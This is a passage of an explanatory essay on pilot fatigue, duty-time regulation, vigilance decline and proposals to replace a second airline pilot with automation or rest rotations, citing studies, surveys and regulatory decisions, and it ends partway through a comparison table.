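Htin would use negligence law to make organisations that deploy AI in high-risk settings design the overseer's job around human limits and train overseers on the system's failures as well as its normal operation. For example, a court might require judges to record their reasoning before they see a risk score. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, Htin would have courts presume the developer negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard.

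## Duty-time limits and what they can prevent

Because two pilots who start work together tend to tire together, regulators also limit how long they may work and require rest between duty periods. These limits prevent the very long duty periods on which accidents seem to be most common. They do less to reduce fatigue on overnight duty periods that are within the limits, and very little to prevent the lapses in attention that set in after a few minutes of watching a screen.

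### Three causes of fatigue

Sleep researchers attribute fatigue to how long a person has been awake, the body clock, and the sleep debt that builds up over several nights of too little sleep.

The need for sleep grows from the moment a person wakes up. In *Fatigue, Alcohol and Performance Impairment* (1997), Dawson and Reid had 40 people do a hand-eye tracking task, once while staying awake for 28 hours and once while drinking alcohol. After 17 hours awake, they performed about as badly as with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the drink-driving limit in much of Europe. After 24 hours, the equivalent level was about 0.10%.

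Those people had woken in the morning, so it was night by the time they had been awake longest, and the body clock probably caused part of the decline. Alertness follows a daily rhythm even in people who have slept well. US rules define the period from 02:00 to 05:59, when people are sleepiest, as the "window of circadian low". The same rhythm makes it hard to sleep during the day, so a pilot who works nights may sleep too little even with enough time off.

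In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (2003), Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues measured sleep debt in 48 healthy volunteers who lived in a laboratory. Most had four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks, while another group went three days without sleep. In one test, the volunteers pressed a button whenever a signal appeared, and the researchers counted any response slower than half a second as a lapse.

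People who had four or six hours in bed lapsed more often as the days went on. By the end, those on six hours were lapsing about as often as people who had missed a whole night's sleep, and those on four hours about as often as people who had missed two. But both groups' ratings of their own sleepiness rose only slightly after the first few days. This is a problem for any rule that relies on tired people to recognise that they are tired.

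### What US airlines must do

US passenger airlines have had to follow Part 117 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Flight and Duty Limitations and Rest Requirements* (2022), since January 2014. Besides limiting each day's flying and duty, it requires rest and sets caps over longer periods:

- **Rest before a duty.** Pilots must have ten consecutive hours off, with the chance of eight hours' uninterrupted sleep.
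- **One week.** Pilots must have had at least 30 consecutive hours off in the previous 168 hours, and their flight duty periods may not exceed 60 hours in total.
- **Four weeks.** The caps are 190 hours of flight duty and 100 hours of flying.
- **One year.** The cap is 1,000 hours of flying, according to eCFR's *§ 117.23 Cumulative limitations* (2012).
- **Consecutive nights.** Pilots may work three duties in a row that reach into the window of circadian low. They may work five if the airline gives them at least two hours' rest in suitable accommodation during each one.

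The daily limits alone would allow a week of 14-hour days. A crew could work from 07:00 until the aircraft parked at 20:30, finish their paperwork by 21:00, rest for ten hours and report again at 07:00. They could do this for four days, but a fifth would take them over the 60-hour weekly cap. Similarly, a pilot who flew 100 hours in every four-week period would reach about 1,300 hours in a year, but the yearly cap of 1,000 flight hours limits the average to about 77 hours per period.

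Airlines can operate longer flights by adding pilots who take turns resting. Three pilots may fly for up to 13 hours and four for up to 17. The longest flight duty period, 19 hours, requires four pilots, a morning start and a bunk in a separate area where the crew can control the light. If the same four pilots have only a reclining seat to rest in, the limit is 15.5 hours. The pilot who will fly the landing must have two consecutive hours available for rest in the second half of the duty period, and the pilot who will monitor the landing must have 90 minutes.

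### The same duty at 07:00 and at 01:00

Regulators account for the body clock by making the limits depend on when a duty starts. The table compares two pilots who each fly two flights in one duty, using the US limits in eCFR's *Table B to Part 117* and the equivalent limits in the EU's air operations regulation.

| | Start at 07:00 | Start at 01:00 |
|---|---|---|
| US maximum flight duty period | 14 hours | 9 hours |
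| Aircraft must park by | 21:00 | 10:00 |
| US maximum flying time | 9 hours | 8 hours |
| US flight duty period with the longest extension before take-off | 16 hours | 11 hours |
| EU maximum flight duty period | 13 hours | 11 hours |

The US night limit is five hours shorter, but it doesn't make the two duties equally tiring. A pilot who gets up at 05:30 for the morning duty has been awake for 15.5 hours by 21:00. A pilot who gets up at 08:00 the day before the night duty, and can't nap, has been awake for 17 hours when the duty starts and 26 hours when it ends. That pilot would be within the legal limit, but awake for longer than the people whom Dawson and Reid compared with drinkers at 0.10% blood alcohol.

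The FAA's guidance on pilots' fitness for duty, *AC 117-3* (2012), advises that a short night's sleep plus naps can be nearly as good as one long sleep, within limits. But Part 117 guarantees pilots only an opportunity to sleep. It requires the same ten hours of rest whether that rest falls at night or in the middle of the day, when sleep is harder.

The start time in the table is the time on the pilot's body clock, which may differ from local time. Suppose a New York crew reports at 07:00 in Paris after a day's rest there. Part 117 treats pilots as adjusted to a distant time zone only after 72 hours in the area or 36 consecutive hours off duty. This crew has had neither, so the airline must use the limit for 01:00, the time in New York, and subtract half an hour from it. Two pilots could then work for only 8.5 hours, so the airline would normally need to add a third to fly them home across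 the Atlantic.

The captain and the airline can together extend a duty by up to two hours if something unforeseen happens before take-off. If the problem arises in the air, they can extend it as far as necessary to land safely. The airline must report any extension of more than 30 minutes to the FAA within ten days, and must correct the cause if it was within the airline's control.

European limits are stricter than American ones for the morning duty and looser for the night duty. The EU has no separate cap on flying time within a single duty, but it requires more rest at a pilot's home base, where time off must be at least as long as the previous duty and never less than 12 hours. The US minimum is ten hours, even after a 14-hour duty. Neither system is stricter overall, and the two-hour gap between them at 01:00 suggests that negotiation shaped the exact figures as much as sleep science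 did. Different rules still apply to smaller European operators, and in February 2026 EASA proposed updating them for air taxis, air ambulances and single-pilot commercial flights.

### Admitting to being too tired

Limits on hours can't account for sleep lost to a crying baby or a noisy hotel, so Part 117 also requires each pilot to declare before a flight that they are fit for duty. A pilot who is too tired must not accept the work, and the airline must not assign it to a pilot who has reported being too tired. If a pilot finds that a rest period won't allow eight hours of uninterrupted sleep, they must tell the airline and can't report for duty until they have had a rest period that does.

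The FAA calls managing fatigue a joint responsibility, because the airline has to provide a real opportunity to rest and the pilot has to use it. But a pilot can have reason to fly tired. Refusing a flight at the last minute may strand 180 passengers and mean explaining the decision to a manager, whereas a tired pilot will almost always land safely without anyone finding out.

Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, surveyed pilots and found that about a third had removed themselves from duty at least once in the previous year. Apart from those on medical flights, these pilots were generally not comfortable doing so and thought it had left managers with a bad impression. This evidence is useful because the ATSB is not a party to disputes over pilots' hours.

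Airlines can also ask the FAA to let them exceed the fixed limits under a fatigue risk management system. They must show that the system protects against fatigue-related accidents at least as well as the normal rules do. It must include a policy, training, fatigue reports from staff, monitoring of crews, a process for reporting incidents, and an evaluation of its own performance.

An airline might use this option for a route slightly longer than the tables allow. It could have pilots on the route keep sleep diaries, wear wrist monitors and take reaction tests before landing, and compare the results with those from a route within the limits. Accidents are too rare to provide a direct comparison. The approach can account for differences between routes that the tables leave out, but it depends on pilots being willing to report that they are tired.

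### Whether longer duties have more accidents

In *Are Pilots at Risk of Accidents Due to Fatigue?* (2003), Goode compared how long pilots had been on duty at the time of an accident with how long pilots were on duty in general. The study covered 55 US airline accidents between 1978 and 1999 in which human error played a part. If fatigue made no difference, the share of accidents in each part of a duty period should match that part's share of pilots' working hours.

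| Hours on duty | Share of working hours | Share of accidents | Number of accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 35% | 27% | 15 |
| 4–6 | 33% | 27% | 15 |
| 7–9 | 23% | 25% | 14 |
| 10–12 | 9% | 15% | 8 |
| 13 or more | 1% | 5% | 3 |

Accidents in or after the thirteenth hour of duty were more than five times as common as the number of hours pilots worked at that stage would predict. That estimate rests on only three accidents, so the true ratio could be anywhere from slightly above one to about 16. Goode also did not separate the effect of a long duty from that of the time of day or the number of flights. A pilot in the thirteenth hour is often landing in the dark after several earlier flights, and might be at higher risk even if not tired.

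If time on duty caused the whole pattern, replacing all work beyond 12 hours with work by fresher crews would have avoided two or three of the 55 accidents. On the same assumption, replacing all work beyond nine hours would have avoided about six, or 11%, but airlines would have had to reassign a tenth of their working hours. Strict limits on hours can therefore be worthwhile, but they don't prevent most errors, since 44 of the 55 accidents happened in the first nine hours.

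Fatigue may contribute to more accidents than long duties do. *Fatigue and the Flight Deck*, an article from Malta's accident investigators, BAAI, cites an estimate that crew fatigue accounts for 15–20% of commercial aviation accidents. The estimate is uncertain because investigators can't measure fatigue after a crash as they can alcohol, so they have to infer it from schedules, sleep histories and mistakes. Still, it's reasonable for the estimate to be higher than Goode's, because a pilot can be exhausted in the second hour of a duty that starts at 03:00.

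Field research supports this. *A Large-Scale European Union Study of Aircrew Fatigue During Long Night and Disruptive Duties* (Sallinen and colleagues, 2020) followed 392 crew members from 24 airlines working under the EU limits, using sleep diaries, wrist monitors and ratings of sleepiness. Leff (2026), in *Study Says 77% Of Airline Pilots Fall Asleep In The Cockpit*, gives the estimated probability of high fatigue at the start of the descent:

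| Type of duty | Probability of high fatigue |
|---|---|
| Daytime | 15% |
| Early start | 19% |
| Late finish | 31% |
| Night | 34% |

If the limits fully compensated for the body clock, the four figures would be similar. But just before one of the most demanding parts of the flight, crews on night duties were more than twice as likely to be very tired as crews on daytime duties. These figures are based on crews' own ratings, not on errors or accidents. The study shows that a good deal of fatigue remains under the limits, but it can't show how much they prevent because it had no comparison group working without them.

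### What European pilots reported in 2026

The European Cockpit Association published a survey in October 2026 that produced alarming headlines. The consultancy Baines Simmons analysed about 7,200 responses from pilots in 32 countries, collected between 4 August and 7 September. EconoTimes' *European Pilot Survey Finds Fatigue Often Goes Unreported* (2026) gives these results:

- 76.8% had experienced at least one episode of brief unintended sleep, head nodding or difficulty staying alert in the cockpit in the previous four weeks.
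- 52% had flown while too fatigued to work at least once in the previous three months.
- 38.8% usually or always lacked enough time off between duties to recover.
- 11.9% trusted their airline's system for reporting fatigue.

The Brussels Times' *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds* (2026) described the first figure as the share who had experienced "involuntary episodes of sleep". But the question combined sleep with struggling to stay awake, so nobody can tell from the answers how many pilots slept. European rules, unlike US rules, also let one pilot take a short planned nap in the cockpit if the workload allows. Leff cites a 2024 field study in which pilots who had taken such naps reacted faster before the descent.

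The sample has a more serious weakness. Pilots chose whether to answer a survey promoted by an organisation that campaigns for stricter limits, and exhausted pilots had more reason to take part. The survey also covered the busiest weeks of the summer. For both reasons, the results probably overstate how common fatigue is across the workforce and the year.

The survey results would be worrying even if the bias were extreme. LSE's *Half of airline pilots report fatigue which could jeopardise passenger safety* (2016) describes an earlier survey of 7,239 pilots, about 14% of Europe's commercial pilots at the time. If the 2026 survey reached a similar share, and every pilot who didn't answer had been fully alert for four weeks, about 11% of all pilots would still have had one of these episodes.

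Comparisons within the survey are also more reliable than the overall figures, as long as tired pilots were equally keen to respond across airlines and countries. At low-cost airlines, 34.1% of pilots reported five or more episodes in four weeks, compared with 19.6% at network airlines, which run connecting flights through large hubs. Malta had the highest share of any country, at 39.3%, followed by Ireland at 36.2%.

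The survey answers about reporting matter most for duty-time limits, which assume that pilots will speak up. When too fatigued to fly, 37.2% of pilots usually reported it, 16.8% usually called in sick and 24.2% usually flew without telling anyone. The last two groups, about 41% of pilots, usually left the airline with no record of their fatigue. An airline with few fatigue reports might conclude that its schedules were safe when its pilots were afraid to complain. According to Boese (2026), in *ECA sieht kaum Fortschritte beim Ermüdungsmanagement der Airlines*, fear of the employer's reaction was the main reason for silence, and little had changed since a similar survey in 2023.

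Captains in Europe can extend a duty beyond its limit in exceptional circumstances. Walsh (2026), in *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*, reports that 38.3% of respondents had used this discretion in the previous four weeks and 15.2% had used it at least twice. EU rules forbid airlines from punishing captains for how they use it, yet 69.1% were at least slightly worried about the consequences of refusing an extension. If captains can't refuse freely, the limit in practice is the normal one plus the extension.

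### When rest becomes expensive

Rest rules cost airlines money because airlines need more pilots to fly the same schedule. When the FAA set up a committee in 2009 to draft new limits, the agency wrote that "the effects of fatigue are universal" and that different kinds of airline should follow the same rules. Its 2010 proposal covered both cargo and passenger airlines. The final rule, published in January 2012, exempted cargo airlines unless they opted in. That exemption was still in force in December 2025, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations.

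The FAA left out cargo airlines because, it said, including them would cost too much for the benefit. It estimated that the rule would cost the industry $297 million and produce benefits worth $247 million to $470 million. The benefit of covering cargo airlines is smaller mainly because fewer people die when a cargo aircraft crashes. US officials then valued each life saved at about $6 million, so preventing a crash that kills two pilots was worth about $12 million, compared with $900 million for one that kills 150 people, not counting the aircraft or anyone on the ground.

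Excluding cargo pilots from the duty-time limits is a consistent way to spend a safety budget, and it resembles the reasoning behind requiring more pilots in larger aircraft. But the exclusion doesn't mean that cargo pilots need less rest. They often fly at night, when the risk of fatigue is highest. A pilots' union challenged the exclusion in court and lost in 2016.

The crash of UPS Flight 1354 shows the danger of pilot fatigue and the limits of regulating it. The cargo plane hit the ground short of the runway in Birmingham, Alabama, before dawn on 14 August 2013, killing both pilots. The NTSB found that the first officer's fatigue contributed to the crash, but attributed that fatigue partly to poor use of off-duty time. A longer rest period would have helped only if the first officer had slept during it.

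India's experience in December 2025 shows what can happen when an airline doesn't hire enough pilots for a new limit. The country's regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation, had published stricter rules in January 2024. The rules increased weekly rest from 36 to 48 hours, extended the official night to 06:00 and cut the night landings allowed per pilot from six to two. The last of these changes took effect on 1 November 2025.

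IndiGo, which carries most of India's domestic passengers, did not have enough crew available. It cancelled 2,507 flights between 3 and 5 December and delayed another 1,852. On 5 December, the regulator exempted IndiGo from some of the night rules until 10 February 2026. It also withdrew a rule that had barred all airlines from counting leave as weekly rest.

The exemption helped stranded passengers, but it rewarded the airline that had prepared least. Other Indian airlines had faced the same deadline without disruption on that scale. In January 2026, the regulator fined IndiGo 222 million rupees, about $2.4 million, after an inquiry found that the airline had planned its schedules too tightly and prepared poorly for the new rules. To enforce a limit on hours, a regulator has to check in advance that employers have enough staff, because it may be unable to let a dominant company stop operating.

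### Why a rested person still misses things

Even a well-rested person can become worse at watching for rare events within minutes of starting. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and it has a different cause and remedy from fatigue.

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signs of submarines. Mackworth built a test to find out and reported the results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Participants sat alone for two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in one-second steps. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key.

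They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26–28% in each half hour after that. Teichner's review, *The Detection of a Simple Visual Signal as a Function of Time of Watch* (1974), found that at least half of the decline usually happened in the first 15 minutes. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews report that the decline can appear within five minutes if the signals are hard to see. They also challenge the idea that people lose concentration because watching is too easy, since participants in such experiments rate the work as demanding and find it stressful.

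A duty limit of eight or nine hours does almost nothing to prevent a decline that mostly happens in the first hour. If a control-room operator performed like Mackworth's participants, cutting the shift from eight hours to six would still leave the miss rate at about 27% for nearly all of the shift. Swapping with a colleague every half hour would keep it at about 16%, if each returned refreshed. Mackworth tested a similar arrangement, and people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show the usual decline.

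Some employers already have to rotate staff for this reason. Under EU airport security rules, people who screen cabin baggage should not normally look at a continuous stream of X-ray images for more than 20 minutes, and must then stop for at least ten. Rotation works well there because each bag is a separate case. It works less well when the watcher needs to know what happened earlier, because each handover takes time and may lose information. Two pilots who swapped roles every 20 minutes would both know the state of the flight, but people taking over from each other in a control room might not know the state of the system they are watching.

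Mackworth's figures may also overstate the problem in real workplaces. The signals were faint and meaningless, nothing else happened for two hours, and no alarm sounded. An operator with more varied work might lose less attention, although one who waits weeks for a real fault might do worse.

Another remedy is to give the watcher active work. The work has to involve the system being watched, unlike the multiplication problems that Skitka gave to co-pilots. Airline pilots in cruise, for example, compare fuel used with fuel planned, talk to controllers and check each waypoint. A pilot alone in cruise would have nobody to share these tasks or relieve the boredom.

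Feedback can help too. When Mackworth told participants immediately whether they had caught or missed each signal, their performance barely declined. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans and promptly tell screeners whether they found them. The fake images also give screeners more to find and give their employer a record of how many they miss.

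## Letting automation stand in for the second pilot

Regulators sometimes let automation replace part of what a second pilot does. US charter companies may fly small aircraft with one pilot and an autopilot, and for 42 years the FAA let some pilots fly certain two-pilot business jets alone. Airliner manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot in the cockpit during cruise while the other sleeps. Nobody has yet shown either that this would be as safe as having two pilots awake or that it would be dangerous.

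### The autopilot exception

Smaller US commercial operators normally need a second in command to carry passengers under IFR, but section 135.105, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception to second in command requirement*, lets an autopilot take that pilot's place. The rule dates from 1978 and comes with several conditions, the first three of which depend on neighbouring sections of the FAA (2012) rules:

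- **Size.** The aircraft must have fewer than ten passenger seats.
- **Certified crew.** The aircraft's own certificate must allow one pilot.
- **Weather.** The flight can't include a Category II approach, in which pilots may descend lower than usual before they have to see the runway.
- **Equipment.** The autopilot must be approved and working, and able to control pitch, roll and yaw.
- **Permission.** The operator must satisfy the FAA that it can fly safely and legally this way. The FAA then adds the permission to the operator's operations specifications, which list what it may do, and can attach limits.
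- **Experience.** On commuter services, the pilot needs at least 100 hours in command of that make and model.

FAA inspectors used to record permission to fly with an autopilot instead of a second pilot as a deviation from the two-pilot rule. The FAA's *Requirements for Issuing Operations Specification A015* (2015) told them to stop, because section 135.105 already allows this substitution. An operator who wants an exemption from a rule has to show that the flight would be as safe as if it followed the rule (an equivalent level of safety), while one who uses the autopilot exception only has to show that the flight would be safe.

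Suppose a company flies eight passengers through cloud in a small turboprop with one pilot. If the autopilot breaks before departure, the company must repair it, find a second pilot or wait until the weather is clear enough to fly by sight. If it breaks in the cloud, the pilot has to fly by hand while navigating and talking to controllers.

The autopilot relieves the pilot of some work, but it can't catch a wrong altitude, and an ordinary one won't land the aircraft if the pilot collapses. FAA lawyers have also declined to treat it as a complete substitute for a second pilot. They concluded in 2014 that an operator using the exception may still need a cockpit voice recorder, as it would with two pilots.

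### The Citation exemptions

Cessna built its Citation 500 series of business jets under two certification standards. One pilot may fly the versions certified as small aircraft if they carry certain extra equipment. The larger versions, which weigh more than 12,500 pounds, need two pilots, but in 1984 the FAA exempted Cessna from this requirement. It later gave exemptions to training providers, which could teach pilots to fly the larger jets alone, test them and sign their logbooks.

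When people raised safety concerns in 1984, the FAA replied that no data specifically showed that flying the smaller versions with one pilot was less safe than flying the larger ones with two. It also expected the exemption to produce data that would help it decide whether to change the general rule.

The FAA began a detailed review in 2024, after learning that some organisations were offering training under other organisations' exemptions. It found incomplete records, and found that providers had used a ground-based device for training that the exemptions required them to conduct in flight. Some examiners had carried out improper tests and falsified records. The review covered 14 exemption holders that trained pilots under Part 61, the general rules on pilot certification. The FAA withdrew or refused to extend the exemptions of 13 of them because they had broken the conditions or ignored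 requests for information. On 29 September 2026, it ended the whole arrangement.

The arrangement was also hard to supervise. The training provider held the exemption, but only the pilot needed it, and the provider was no longer involved once the pilot qualified. A pilot could keep flying alone without knowing that the provider's exemption had ended.

The FAA's other main argument was based on a review of 18 years of accidents. Among Citations flown by one pilot, the larger models had about twice the accident rate of the smaller ones. Neither group had a second pilot, so the comparison can't measure how much a second pilot helps. The larger jets might have had more accidents because they were older or harder to fly, or because their pilots were badly trained.

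The FAA also calculated the accident rate per aircraft instead of per flight hour. Suppose each group had 200 aircraft, and the larger jets had 20 accidents and the smaller ones had 10. If the larger jets flew twice as many hours, both groups would have the same rate per flight hour.

Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, said at an industry convention in October that single-pilot Citations flown under the exemption had more than twice the accident rate of two-pilot operations, according to AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026). That would be a more useful comparison than the one in the FAA's notice.

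The notice also mentions two fatal crashes in 2025. One, near San Diego in May, killed six people. The FAA found that an examiner had given the pilot an improper test six months earlier. The other, at Statesville, North Carolina, in December, killed seven. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that one person on board was qualified to command the aircraft and nobody else was qualified as second in command. Investigators had not established a probable cause for either crash when the FAA acted, so neither shows that a second pilot would have made a difference.

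Two industry groups, the National Business Aviation Association and Citation Jet Pilots, objected that the FAA had not warned operators directly or released its accident data. They asked for a delay of at least 90 days and argued that the FAA could still act against individual offenders in the meantime (Ryan, 2026, *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions*). Bedford was open to a new arrangement involving more training and approved aircraft modifications, but the FAA had announced no policy change by 22 October (Ryan, 2026, *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*).

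The industry is right that the accident comparison is weak. The training failures were a better reason to end the exemptions, which had replaced the second pilot with extra training for the first. Once the FAA couldn't tell which pilots had received that training, it had little basis for treating them as safe to fly alone. This argument doesn't apply to pilots who can prove they were properly trained, so the FAA could reasonably offer them a way to requalify.

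### How one pilot would fly while the other sleeps

Under extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), two pilots would take turns resting during cruise. Manufacturers asked EASA to consider the idea, arguing that cockpits are already automated enough to allow it. EASA commissioned researchers at the Dutch and German aerospace centres to assess it, and Rutten and colleagues published the final report in June 2025.

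The manufacturers proposed roughly this procedure:

1. The pilots confirm that the autopilot is on, that no serious fault exists and that they expect no difficult weather or closed airspace.
2. They review the aircraft's condition, the route ahead and what to do in an emergency.
3. One pilot leaves to rest. The other flies, navigates and talks to controllers alone.
4. The resting pilot wakes, waits until fully alert and catches up on the state of the flight.
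5. The pilots discuss what has happened and divide the work for the next part of the flight.

If a difficult problem arises or the work becomes too much, the lone pilot ends the arrangement early and wakes the other.

One pilot would fly alone for 120 to 150 minutes at a time. In the simulator trials, each period lasted 150 minutes, including the time the resting pilot needed to wake up, recover and be briefed. If recovery took 35 minutes, the upper end in earlier research, the resting pilot would have less than two hours to fall asleep and sleep.

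Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit from eMCO because they assumed that the EU would not extend its duty-time limits for it. Airlines would have to pay for new equipment and training, and they could save on pilots only if regulators let two people work the long duties that now require three or four.

### What happened in the simulators

The researchers ran two sets of trials. One used an Airbus A320 simulator to study sleep, fatigue and boredom, and the other used an A350 simulator to study normal flying and emergencies.

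In the A320 trials, pilots flying alone found the workload comfortable but were bored throughout. Crews reported high fatigue in 80% of cases, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The greatest risk on a quiet flight may therefore be that the pilot on duty falls asleep too, with nobody in the next seat to notice.

The A320 crews also dealt with an engine fire, and they did as well after cutting short a period of eMCO as when they had not. This is encouraging, but the test was easier because the resting pilot was already in the cockpit when the fire started, having been called back for another reason. That pilot had been awake for less than three minutes. The trial therefore tested how a recently reunited crew would respond to a fire, not how a pilot would respond alone.

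The A350 trials included a passenger who became seriously ill. Pilots who woke their colleague early, because they expected the work to increase, had a lower workload than those who waited. One pilot chose the wrong diversion airport. The crew found the mistake only after the resting pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together, using a set method for comparing options and risks.

This single wrong choice shows how a colleague's absence can delay a correction, but not how often lone pilots make such mistakes. Two-pilot crews can make them too. The researchers recommended that pilots discuss possible diversion airports and their weather before one of them goes to rest, which would leave the lone pilot with less to work out.

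The A350 crews also faced a complex system failure. The lone pilot's workload sometimes became high, although it varied greatly between crews. The pilots thought one person would need a working autopilot to complete all the necessary steps. Some failures disconnect the autopilot, so a manufacturer would have to design an aircraft that kept at least some automatic control after such failures. Almost all the participants were concerned about having nobody to monitor and cross-check their actions.

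In an earlier study, published in 2017, NASA and the FAA compared airline pilots flying alone with two-pilot crews as they dealt with failures in a Boeing 737-800 simulator. The lone pilots reported a significantly higher workload and rated safety and performance significantly lower, though they still overcame the failures. The results suggest that a lone pilot has less capacity to spare if something else goes wrong, but they don't show how often that would cause an accident.

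### Waking the other pilot

People think and react less well for a while after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. Rutten and colleagues detected no effect of it on the crews' performance in their trials. Their samples were small, so they still recommended planning for up to 35 minutes of sleep inertia, based on earlier research.

A fixed recovery period is hard to enforce. Most participants in the A350 trials struggled to keep to it, and several thought it unrealistic in a real emergency, especially if the resting pilot was the captain. A captain who wakes to learn that the aircraft has a serious fault is unlikely to wait half an hour before stepping in. Letting pilots judge their own readiness isn't a good alternative, because people who have just woken tend to overestimate how well they can perform.

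If an aircraft at 35,000 feet suddenly loses cabin pressure, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds to act effectively without extra oxygen. Rutten and colleagues were not sure that a sleeping pilot could wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time. A failure that incapacitated the pilot in the cockpit could therefore incapacitate the backup pilot as well.

Toilet breaks are a more ordinary problem. The lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for periods that could last two and a half hours, but healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average. A pilot who couldn't wait would have to leave the aircraft to a colleague who might have woken only minutes earlier.

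Sleep inertia matters wherever an organisation relies on waking someone to deal with a problem. Suppose software runs a chemical plant overnight and an alarm wakes the engineer on call at 03:00. If a fault could cause damage within ten minutes, the engineer would have to diagnose it while still groggy. The plant would need either someone awake on site or equipment that automatically put it into a safe state, giving the engineer time to wake up fully.

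### Detecting that the pilot has stopped coping

A pilot in the next seat can notice closed eyes, sweating or a strange decision, and ask a question to find out more. Manufacturers told the researchers that eMCO aircraft would have systems to monitor the lone pilot, but did not explain how, or how well, they would work. Rutten and colleagues considered several possibilities and found a serious weakness in each.

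| Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Camera that tracks the eyes and eyelids | Sunglasses and changing light may make it unreliable |
| Sensors for heart or brain activity | Pilots are unlikely to accept wearing them |
| Software that looks for illogical control inputs | A pilot in cruise may go a long time without making any |
| Prompt that the pilot must answer at intervals | It may cause false alarms or interrupt other work |
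| Visits from cabin crew | They may come too late, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew |

The researchers found no single device that could detect every kind of incapacitation. They concluded that a replacement for the second pilot would have to detect problems about as well as a person does. In the 1971 simulator study of subtle incapacitation, human detection took an average of 90 seconds. If a flight attendant visited every 15 minutes and the pilot was equally likely to fall ill at any moment, detection would take an average of seven and a half minutes, even with an attendant who recognised the problem at once.

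That standard may be stricter than necessary for cruise. Under the medical 1% rule, a collapse in cruise is considered far less urgent than one near the ground. If the automation could reliably keep the aircraft safe for ten minutes, a delay of seven and a half minutes might be acceptable, but not if the pilot had collapsed because the cabin was losing pressure, or if a storm lay ahead.

Sudden collapse would also be rare. If each flight included two 150-minute periods with one pilot alone, that pilot would become fully incapacitated on about one flight in a million, based on the rate US airlines recorded from 1993 to 1998. Judging by the A320 trials, drowsiness is much more common, so a system that reliably detected it would probably be more useful than one that only detected a collapse. Such a system could also wake the pilot before anything went wrong.

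### Why EASA was not convinced

EASA concluded that an equivalent level of safety between eMCO and two-pilot flying "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. It named five unsolved problems: fatigue, sleep inertia, cross-checks, monitoring for incapacitation, and physical needs such as toilet breaks.

The burden of proof explains much of this conclusion. Anyone who wants to depart from a safety rule has to show that the alternative is as safe, so regulators can reject an idea for lack of evidence without finding that it is dangerous. The trials could not have settled the question, because they involved few crews and the manufacturers withheld details of the systems that were supposed to replace the second pilot. The crews also had no specific procedure for briefing a pilot called back early, so better procedures might have solved some of their difficulties in working together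 again.

Small trials can't prove that eMCO is safe, either. If 20 crews all handled an emergency successfully, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. Failures that crash an airliner have to be far rarer than that, and a trial of that size can't show that they are.

The strongest safety objection to eMCO is the lack of a cross-check. Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could check all of a lone pilot's decisions, whereas moving the toilet might solve the problem of toilet breaks and better sensors might detect a sleeping pilot. Software can check predictable tasks, for example by detecting a route too long for the fuel on board. It is much harder to write software that recognises a poor choice of airport when the runway is short, the weather is worsening and a passenger needs a particular hospital.

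EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "Smart Cockpit" and use it first with two pilots. The cockpit would reduce workload, monitor the pilots' alertness and performance, and protect against security threats. Gilbert notes in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that EASA had set this direction in its January 2025 safety plan, before the final report appeared.

This order is sensible because the equipment could make two-pilot flights safer while regulators learned how reliable it was. United's arbitrators reasoned similarly when they kept a third person in the Boeing 737 for an introductory period. But two-pilot flights couldn't show how drowsy or careless pilots would become after two hours alone, even if they showed that a camera detects drowsiness. Rutten and colleagues found hardly any evidence on this, so someone would still have to run larger trials of lone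 pilots before any airline relied on them.

### Removing the second pilot from the whole flight

Single-pilot operations would go further than eMCO, since there would be no colleague on board to wake. Rutten and colleagues considered four versions of this idea in their separate report.

The simplest option would apply the rules for small single-pilot aircraft to existing airliners. The researchers rejected it because regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft. Another option would train a flight attendant or other employee on board as a backup pilot, but that person would have to be on every flight and stay in practice. A third would have a pilot on the ground help when needed, which would require a secure and reliable connection. If the ground pilot followed one flight throughout, the airline would still be paying two pilots.

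The remaining version would replace the second pilot with automation. Because the only pilot might collapse at any moment, the aircraft would have to be able to abandon or complete a take-off, choose an airport, fly there and land by itself. An aircraft that could do all this would need a pilot mainly for unexpected decisions. For the rest of the flight, the pilot would monitor a system that rarely needed help, which people do badly.

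Some small aircraft already have part of this automation. Rutten and colleagues list systems that automatically start a descent when the cabin loses pressure, steer around other aircraft or guide a pilot to an airport after an engine failure. Others can land the aircraft in an emergency, when a passenger presses a button or the system detects that the pilot can't fly. Automatic landing on an airliner, by contrast, relies on pilots to choose the runway and set up the approach.

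In December 2025, Garmin's Autoland system landed a King Air turboprop near Denver after the aircraft lost cabin pressure. Garmin called this the system's first complete use in a real emergency. The two pilots on board put on oxygen masks and chose to leave the system in control. The landing shows that the technology can work outside a test, but the pilots could have intervened if it had failed.

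Automation would need a much longer record than this to replace the second pilot on an airliner. Under the assumptions of the 1% rule, a second pilot prevents all but one in 1,000 incapacitations from becoming a fatal accident. An automatic system would have to match that for a lone pilot to be allowed the same medical risk. Testers would need about 3,000 landings without a failure to be 95% confident it met that standard, and the landings would have to cover the weather, faults and airports it would encounter in service. The system would also have to withstand deliberate interference, since people have already jammed and faked the satellite signals that aircraft use to navigate.

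Even a perfect emergency landing system would replace only part of the second pilot's work, as this comparison shows:

| Second pilot's task | Ordinary autopilot | Emergency landing system | Colleague asleep on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the aircraft under control in cruise | Yes | Yes | After waking |
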